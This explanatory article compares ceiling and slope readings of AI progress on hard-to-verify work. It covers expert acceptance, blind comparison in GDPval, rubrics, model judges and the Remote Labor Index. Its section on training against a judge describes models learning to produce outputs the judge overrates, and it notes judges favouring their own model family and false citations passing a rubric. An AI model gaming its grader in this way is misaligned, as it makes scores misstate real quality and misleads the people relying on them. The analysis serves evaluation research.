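# Measuring AI Progress on Hard-to-Verify Tasks: Ceiling and Slope Readings

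## Hard-to-verify tasks and two ways of reading progress on them

Researchers mostly measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are easiest to build where an answer key or an automatic test exists, but much professional work has neither. Research proposals, legal memos and experiment designs vary in quality, and people pay well for better ones, but no program can determine which are better.

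People who follow the field disagree about how fast AI systems are improving at hard-to-verify tasks. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people are measuring different things. Some look at whether the output is good enough for a professional to use, while others look at how much better it is than the previous model's output. Each new model can improve on the last even if none of them produces output that a professional could use.

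### What makes an output hard to check

A task is verifiable if someone can check its output quickly and mechanically, for example by running tests or checking a proof. A task is hard to verify if assessing its output requires human judgment that is costly, slow or open to dispute.

A programmer who asks a language model for a function that converts dates from one format to another can check it with unit tests, which feed the function known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A computer can run hundreds of these tests in about a second. A research proposal has no correct version to compare it with. An experienced reviewer can catch bad statistics, but whether the idea was worth pursuing becomes clear only after a team has pursued it, perhaps for years, and even then a null result might reflect poor execution. A clerk can confirm in an afternoon that the cases cited in a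 legal memo exist, but judging whether the memo weighs them sensibly takes a senior lawyer, whose time is expensive, and another senior lawyer might disagree. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that work is even harder to evaluate in real workplaces, because tasks depend on other tasks and goals shift during the work.

Being verifiable is different from having a right answer. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of a chemistry question about whether a certain reaction pathway will yield a certain substance. The question has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. By contrast, anyone can check in a minute whether a poem satisfies a list of formal constraints, even though the poem has no single right version.

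Verifiability is also a matter of degree. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test on a population. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written an answer key, and code becomes quick to check once someone has written good tests. The form of the output matters too. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats long proofs in general as "unverifiable data" because there is no short reference answer to match them against.

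Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. The date function does well on all five if the tests are thorough. The legal memo does badly on agreement and speed, and the research proposal does badly on nearly all five.

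Mechanical checks have limits too, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that a score that is easy to compute and reproduce may still be a poor measure of the goal. One of its examples is question answering over search results, where a common automatic score can reward a model for extracting the wrong passage. Similarly, a function can pass every test and still be code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain.

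### Why training is expected to favour checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose solutions a program can check. The model, which has already learned to imitate human text, attempts a problem, and the program scores the attempt, often with just 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the process repeats over a very large number of attempts. Toner explains that developers like this method because human graders are slow and expensive, and harder tasks need more specialised graders, while with an automatic grader the main limit on training is computing power. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field each year, dates the start of the RLVR wave to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models.

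The best-known argument that this favours checkable work comes from Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025). Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify it as explicit steps, as with bookkeeping. With neural networks, a developer instead specifies an objective and lets training search for a program that meets it, so the best predictor is now whether a model can practise the task. To practise, he says, the model must be able to start again and make many attempts, and some automatic process must reward each attempt. Models can improve quickly on tasks that meet these conditions, and perhaps pass the best human experts. On other tasks, improvement has to come from imitating human examples or from skills that happen to generalise. Karpathy therefore expects a "jagged" frontier, with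 mathematics and code far ahead of creative and strategic work.

By this argument, the difficulty with the research proposal is the lack of an automatic reward. A model can start a new proposal at any time and write thousands of them with little effort, but running the research to supply the reward would make each attempt much harder to repeat.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei makes a similar claim, which he calls "verifier's law", and cites as support that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also observes that benchmarks without quick, objective checking struggle to become popular. If so, few past benchmarks were hard to verify, and the historical record provides little evidence of how models would have performed on such benchmarks.

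Developers also chose where to focus their effort. Karpathy published *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a language model's summary of a 2026 talk. It amends the original thesis to say that strength in a domain depends on the product of four factors: verifiability, the attention laboratories give the domain in training, data coverage and economic value. Code scores highly on all four, so its rapid progress does not show how much verifiability contributes on its own.

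Easy checking also helps AI systems after training. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay on software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that write their own tests and then work for long stretches to pass them, recovering from mistakes as they go. The essay distinguishes tasks that the AI can check for itself, tasks that only its developers can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. It reports an impression that performance drops most between the first and second categories. If that is right, a fair part of the advantage on code comes from checking during the work, and comparisons between code and legal memos overstate the effect of RLVR alone.

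Developers are meanwhile trying to extend the same kind of training to work that is harder to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys methods that derive the reward from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader uses to score an output. There was still no general solution by April 2026, when The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* noted that a rumoured "universal verifier" from OpenAI had produced nothing concrete. Whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to less checkable ones is a separate empirical question.

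### The two readings, with an example

The professional bar is the quality at which a client, manager or expert would accept work without changes. An Epoch AI essay on how close AI is to taking its author's job uses a similar standard, requiring a product good enough that the author would want to use it in practice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article for the author from supplied data. The article looked acceptable, but it had enough problems of style and accuracy that the author would have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

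A ceiling reading measures progress by comparing current output with a fixed standard, usually professional quality. A slope reading measures progress by how fast a graded score rises across successive models. The labels are descriptive, and the same person may use both readings.

In a hypothetical example, five successive models write legal memos, which experienced lawyers grade from 0 to 100. A partner would send a memo to a client unchanged only if it scored at least 85.

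| Model | Typical score | Gain on previous model | Reaches the bar of 85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | No |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | No |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | No |

On the ceiling reading, all five models fail (last column). A partner who tried each one and asked only "can I send this?" would reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. On the slope reading, quality has risen by ten points with each release, and the next model should score 90 and clear the bar.

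Both descriptions are accurate. The ceiling reading is useful to the partner with a client waiting, since a memo that scores 80 still needs a lawyer's time. But it shows only five identical failures, which are a poor guide for a firm deciding how many junior lawyers to hire next year.

A forecast from the slope assumes that gains stay the same size near the bar. Perhaps the early points are awarded for clear structure and correct citations, and the last fifteen for a sense of which argument will persuade a judge. The sixth model might then score 82. The ceiling reading depends heavily on where the bar is set. If the partner had accepted a score of 78, the first four models would have failed and the fifth would have succeeded, and the ability would have seemed to arrive all at once.

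### Other meanings of "ceiling" and "slope"

Writers on AI progress use "ceiling" for at least three things. The ceiling reading concerns the level attained, which for the fifth model above is 80. A ceiling effect is a fault of the measuring instrument, in which scores near the maximum no longer distinguish better work from good work. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and the small differences among recent models may be noise. A plateau is a level at which the capability itself would stop improving under present methods. If the next three models after the fifth all wrote memos worth 80 on a scale that runs to 100, that would be some evidence of a plateau.

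Ceiling effects and plateaus both produce a flat line on a chart. Testing the models on harder tasks or grading on a finer scale can help distinguish them. Five failures to meet a professional standard are evidence of neither, because scores below that standard may still be rising.

"Slope" has two meanings. In a slope reading, it is the gain from one model to the next over time. The duration slope is how steeply a single model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It matters for time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR popularised. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%.

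Duration slopes are easiest to express in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a success rate *p*, this is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 1.39, 90% about 2.20 and 99% about 4.60. Rates below 50% give negative values, such as about −1.39 for 20%. Log-odds show differences near 100% that percentages compress. Going from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5, reflecting the removal of ten out of every eleven failures.

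Suppose two models each succeed half the time on one-hour tasks. Model A's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 whenever task length doubles, so it reaches 80% success on tasks about 2.3 doublings shorter, or roughly 12 minutes long. Model B's duration slope is twice as steep, so it reaches 80% on tasks of about 27 minutes. The models have the same 50% time horizon, but their 80% horizons differ by more than a factor of two. None of these figures measures how quickly either developer's models are improving from one release to the next.

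### Why the choice of reading matters

AI's weakness on hard-to-verify work often comes up in arguments about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach milestones such as automating AI research. Choosing a research direction takes judgment, which current training methods teach poorly, and feedback on the choice is slow. If that judgment remains a bottleneck, full automation could come well after AI has mastered the engineering. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes a forecaster who expects end-to-end coding within one or two years but has some "fundamental uncertainty", even on long timescales, about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

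In Redwood Research's essay, the author nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, in large part because of results on checkable software tasks. He also lists evidence for a lower probability, including the poor "taste" and "judgment" of current systems in many domains, which he thinks are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. At the current rate, AI seems to him at least several years away from matching the research taste of top human experts.

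Others reply that the gap may be closing unseen. People who judge models by whether they would use the output will record repeated failures while quality climbs from 40 to 80, and a small replication exercise scored on 14 separate requirements suggests that this has happened at least once. The reply is a good answer to anyone who infers a lack of progress from a lack of usable work. It is much weaker against the claim that judgment is improving slowly, because that claim is already about slope. Redwood Research makes this claim, though it rests largely on the author's own experience with the models. A slope reading can also support long timelines if the slope is shallow. If the five models in the example had gained two points per release instead of ten, the fifth would score 48, and the bar would be another 19 releases away. A partner who only asked whether the memos were ready to send could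 not tell this case from the original. Telling them apart requires a graded score for work that has no answer key.

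## How an output without an answer key gets a score

A person or a model has to read and score outputs that have no answer key, such as legal memos and research proposals. Evaluators mostly use one of four methods: an expert decides whether the work is acceptable, an expert compares it blind with a professional's version, a person grades it against a rubric, or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) takes the person's place. Each method has its own errors, some of which can hide progress or create the appearance of it.

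### Expert acceptance

An expert reads the request and the output and says whether they would accept the work. The pass rate is the share of outputs the expert accepts. Evaluators often ask for a rating as well, to give partial credit to work that falls short. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, and an MIT survey of workers both rely on this kind of judgment.

METR has tried the method on code, where automatic tests supply a second grade for the same work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent writes patches for 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and a patch counts as correct if it passes unit tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet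 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31 to see how often the tests rejected good code, and found that they had done so on one issue out of 27.

The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and rated from 0 to 100% how close it was to a version they could merge. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

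Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection can show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one fell short only on code quality.

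METR also estimated that the acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. METR acknowledges that this is weak evidence of a slower trend. Counting only models that were the best available at their release cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test pass rate.

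The agents had one attempt and no reviewer's comments to respond to, whereas human developers usually revise. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the quality problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were also far larger, averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results are not strictly comparable.

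Acceptance takes qualified reviewers' time, and their standards vary. The human patches averaged about 90% on the progress rating, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The reviewers seem to have considered most of these patches nearly finished but disagreed about whether the remaining flaws mattered. If so, a pass rate is noisiest for work close to the acceptance threshold.

### Blind comparison with a professional's work

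An expert can say which of two pieces of work is better without a private standard for what is acceptable. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark on such comparisons. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total wages, keeping only those in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work, which gave 44 occupations.

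Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the professional produced. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reproduces one of these tasks, which is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and humans graded a subset of 220, five per occupation. The tasks in this subset take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

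Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and the files and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. The model's deliverable wins, ties or loses against the professional's. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000, though experts probably work faster on tasks they have seen before.

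The time spent checking also limits how much time the models save. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time when an expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task if the attempt is worse than the professional's. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 = 246 for redoing the task. The total of 360 minutes is only 11% less than the 404 a professional would need alone.

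According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties, so readers need to check which one a headline uses. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate of wins plus ties in the original paper, at 47.6%. OpenAI's later figures are much higher.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
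| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | OpenAI |

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and the small gaps between recent models may mean little. In the same release, the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard GPT-5.5. But the rise from under half to over four fifths is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

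Beating a professional's work is different from meeting a professional standard. When OpenAI had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's version. So work that loses is often still usable, and work that wins can be unusable if the professional's version was poor too.

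Unlike most real work, the tasks also come with nearly all the context in the request. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Experts also disagree about comparisons. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two experts' scores. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders choosing win or loss by coin toss would average 50%. If there were no ties, and each grader independently picked the worse deliverable with the same probability *e*, agreement would be (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 71% when *e* is about 18%. The 18% figure is only a rough guide, because for some pairs there may be no fact about which is better.

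The grading was also not fully blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Experts could often have guessed which deliverable came from an AI, so any views they held about AI writing could have influenced their grades.

### Rubrics scored by people

Experts can do part of the judging before any output exists by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader then marks as met or unmet. A rubric for the legal memo might require it to name the filing deadline, cite the leading case and warn the client about the weakest argument. Writing the criteria is slow, but marking them is quicker than making an open-ended judgment, and a less senior lawyer can often do it.

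The marks can be combined into two quite different scores. One is the share of criteria met, which gives partial credit. The other is the share of outputs that meet every criterion, which is closer to a professional standard. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer to one of its medical questions met 90.9% of that question's criteria, but Artificial Analysis recorded a fail because its headline score requires all of them. A model judge marked the answer, but human markers would also have to choose between the two scores.

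Small marking errors add up when an output has to meet every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria and the grader mistakenly marks a met criterion as unmet 2% of the time. A flawless memo then has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of getting full marks, even though the grader credits it with 98% of the criteria on average.

Graders also differ in how harshly they mark (severity) and how much they avoid the ends of a scale (centrality). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) points to statistical models that separate these habits from the quality of the work. In a simple version, the log-odds that a grader marks a criterion as met equal the output's quality minus the criterion's difficulty minus the grader's severity. The evaluator can estimate all three if enough graders mark overlapping sets of outputs. Without the overlap, an evaluator who hires stricter graders for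 the newest model could mistake the graders' strictness for a lack of progress.

Statistical adjustment can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. A legal memo can name the deadline, cite the case and include the warning, and still give advice that an experienced lawyer would think foolish. Rubrics are probably weakest at measuring judgment, because experts with good judgment often can't list in advance what they would look for.

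### Model judges

A model judge can do any of these jobs. It receives the request, the output and grading instructions, and returns a verdict in the same form a person would use. It is much cheaper and faster than an expert, so evaluators can grade every new model soon after release. They have to test whether its verdicts match an expert's.

For GDPval, OpenAI built an automated grader on GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with those of the human experts. The grader agreed with a human 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only five points, is larger than it looks because chance alone gives about 50% agreement. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, if human graders err 18% of the time, the automated grader errs about 25% of the time.

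The automated grader also agreed with the experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. OpenAI links this to earlier research in which language models favoured their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's, and two human experts also agreed with each other most often about these models. A grader that does well on older models may therefore do less well on the models that people most want to measure. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader, for example because checking them needed internet access, and still recommends grading by human experts.

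Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses model judges for GDPval-AA, its own version of the benchmark. It compares models with one another instead of with professionals and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. On the conventional Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best.

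Comparing models with each other avoids the ceiling effect that appears when models beat the professional nearly every time. But the ratings are no longer tied to professional work. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set human experts at about 1000, while the current version instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A rating of 1866 shows that a model does better than its rivals, but it doesn't show whether a client would accept its work.

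The judges have changed too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro judged every comparison and GPT-5.2 led with 1428. A panel of three models later replaced Gemini 3 Pro as judge, so the difference between 1428 and 1866 is meaningless as a measure of progress. Costa treats the judge as part of the measuring instrument, along with the benchmark version and the computing budget, and cites research in which a different judge gave the same responses different scores. To plot a trend, evaluators need to keep the same judge throughout or have the new judge grade the old outputs.

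A panel can assign each comparison to one judge instead of taking a vote. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this approach for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, which draws one of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at random for each comparison. Using a panel reduces the effect of judges favouring their own model family but doesn't remove it. If every judge favours its own family equally, Anthropic's models benefit in about a third of their comparisons and Meta's in none.

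In AA-Briefcase, the judge also has less information than a careful expert would, because it applies the rubric without access to the sources that the work cites. It is instructed to accept a citation that is present, specific and well formed, so a convincing false citation could pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark from the same company, addresses this by checking the work against the source documents and giving no credit for a task that contains a material fabrication.

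### How grader error changes each reading

Suppose a partner at the law firm wrongly rejects 20% of acceptable memos and wrongly accepts 20% of unacceptable ones. If a share *p* of a model's memos is acceptable, the partner accepts a share 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* of them.

| Model | Memos that are acceptable | Memos that the partner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 26% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
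| C | 90% | 74% |

A flawless model would score 80% here, so someone reading the ceiling could mistake the partner's errors for a plateau. The errors also reduce the slope, since a real gain of 80 points from A to C appears as 48. If three partners with the same error rate voted on each memo and made their errors independently, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time and the measured gain would be 63 points.

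METR's study shows the size of this effect on real data. Maintainers accepted 68% of human patches. Before adjusting for this, their acceptance rate for AI patches was 35 points below the test pass rate and rose 15.5 points a year more slowly. After the adjustment, the differences were 24 points and 9.6 points a year. Nearly a third of the gap, and more than a third of the difference in trend, came from maintainers rejecting patches that their own projects had once merged. Dividing by 68% corrects for good work that graders reject, but not for bad work that they accept.

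Bias towards polish, by contrast, can make a firm see steady progress when the advice has not improved. Suppose half of every model's memos are acceptable, and the partner accepts all of those plus 40% of the unacceptable memos that look polished. Suppose also that polished memos make up 20% of model A's output, 50% of B's and 80% of C's, and are equally common among acceptable and unacceptable memos. The partner then accepts 54% of A's memos, 60% of B's and 66% of C's. Adding more partners with the same taste would not remove this bias.

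A constant bias mostly distorts the ceiling reading. If graders always mark AI work down because they recognise its style, every model looks further from the bar than it is, but the trend may still be accurate. The slope reading becomes unreliable when the bias changes from one model to the next, which may happen here because writing style also changes.

GDPval gives some reason to suspect that graders reward appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text but between 45% and 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap doesn't prove that graders were rewarding appearance.

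In a more direct experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and avoid unusual characters. Its PDFs no longer had the black squares that had spoiled more than half of them, and its win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. The prompt gave the model no new knowledge of law or nursing. Polish is still part of quality, since a client would be right to object to a report full of black squares, but graders make a mistake when they judge the rest of the work by it.

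Length is easier to correct for than how persuasive a weak argument sounds, because a program can measure length and nobody has an equally simple measure of persuasiveness. Artificial Analysis, for example, adjusts for length in its scores for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that a model judge grades against rubrics written by doctors.

### When a model trains against its judge

All of this assumes that the model has not been rewarded for the judge's mistakes. This assumption fails if developers use the judge's score as a training reward, as they have begun to do with rubrics. The model then learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs that the judge overrates.

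Suppose the judge's score is the sum of real quality and the effect of some quirk, such as a tendency to overrate confident phrasing, and that the two vary independently and by equal amounts among the model's attempts. If the highest-scoring attempt is picked, on average only half of the apparent gain is real. Longer training could make that share smaller if the model learns phrasing that the judge reliably overrates, which may be easier to learn than better legal judgment.

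In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI used a mild version of this selection, without any training. GPT-5 produced four versions of each deliverable, and a GPT-5 judge picked one to submit. If the GPT-5-based grader had then scored the results, the same preferences would have affected both the selection and the score.

Evaluators can look for the problem by having experts who played no part in the training grade the same outputs without knowing who or what wrote them. If the judge's scores have risen by ten points and the experts' by two, most of the rise in the judge's scores comes from the model learning what the judge rewards. This check needs the slow, expensive human grading that the judge was supposed to replace, although grading a sample of the outputs may be enough.

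## Instruments that test against a professional standard

To take a ceiling reading, an evaluator collects real work tasks, sets the standard the outputs must meet, has a qualified judge accept or reject each output, and reports the pass rate. A law firm could do this with 100 old client requests. A model would get each request along with the papers the firm had at the time, and a partner would decide whether the firm could have sent the model's memo instead of its own.

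Each of these choices can change the result. The firm could pick requests where everything relevant was already in the file, which suits a model that can't phone the client. It could compare the model with its best associate or its worst. A partner who spends ten minutes on each memo will miss mistakes that an hour would turn up.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Scale AI chose freelance projects for the index because each is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable.

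For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that need physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, and those whose results can't be judged immediately, such as search engine optimisation. They then bought past projects from experienced freelancers, at an average of $41 per sample, and added some work they found online and had permission to use. After review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. These had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects ran past 100 hours or $10,000. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of the longer projects, which asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations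 of its features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the RLI because AI could already do many of those projects, and they left out most legal work for privacy reasons. Every deliverable also had to open in a web-based viewer, which, as Brand and Burnham point out, tilts the benchmark towards multimedia. An automation rate of 2.5%, to use the RLI's name for its pass rate, therefore probably understates the share of remote work that AI could do. The RLI also provides little evidence about how well AI can write legal memos.

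### How the graders decided

The developers first tried a rubric for each project and gave it up, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Instead, a grader reads the brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable, opens the AI's files and gives one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse than the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
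3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

A verdict of 2 or 3 counts as a pass, and the majority of three graders decides. Graders were to excuse small mistakes and minor omissions in the AI's work if the freelancer's work had similar ones. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with 109 minutes for a first-time GDPval grader.

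Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected almost every deliverable, so much of this agreement could be chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The audits are better evidence. The developers rechecked every pass, and two of them regraded 50 random projects and found no wrong rejections. With a sample that small, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong at 95% confidence. Correcting that many would have raised the best score at launch from 2.5% to about 8%.

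### Scores at launch

Manus, an AI agent sold as a finished product, had the highest automation rate at launch, with six acceptable projects out of 240. Those six were cheap projects, worth a combined $1,720 of the collection's $143,991.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons into four overlapping groups. Of the AI deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. In one inconsistent deliverable, a house's appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Failures like these are weak evidence about professional taste, because any client could have spotted them, and so could an agent able to watch its own video. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and web-based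 charts.

The same team also computed relative scores. Graders compared two AI deliverables for the same project and chose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both were already acceptable. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings on the conventional scale, with the freelancers' rating fixed at 1,000.

| Agent | Acceptable projects (of 240) | Automation rate | Elo rating |
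|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |

The best and worst agents' automation rates differ by four projects, which could easily be luck. The Elo ratings also use the failed projects. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro implies that graders would prefer its work about 64% of the time, even though both nearly always fail. These comparisons were harder to make. Graders agreed on 56.9% of the three-way verdicts, where chance would give about 33%, but they picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

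Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models are "steadily improving" and that newer ones generally rank higher. Their launch data support this only weakly. Manus ranked first with deliverables mostly produced in June 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, ranked fourth. The agents also ran in different software. The ratings did establish that graders could tell failing agents apart, which is necessary for any slope reading.

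### The rise to 15.8%

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard was very different in July 2026. The table lists selected results, with project counts calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Acceptable projects (of 240) | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best at launch) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
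| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder explains that graders had judged only 218 of its 240 projects when that figure came out.

The rise from six projects to 38 is too large to be chance, but better models explain only part of it. At launch, agents typically had an hour and at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in the same setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had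 $50, but largely because Fable 5 costs more to run. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from the model.

Success rates on RLI were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against computing time horizons from RLI results.

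### Research papers judged by the people who asked the question

An RLI grader can compare the work with a finished deliverable and usually see what is wrong within minutes. Research is harder to judge because the reviewer also has to decide whether the experiments answer a question worth asking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave this job to people who had already spent months on the same research question.

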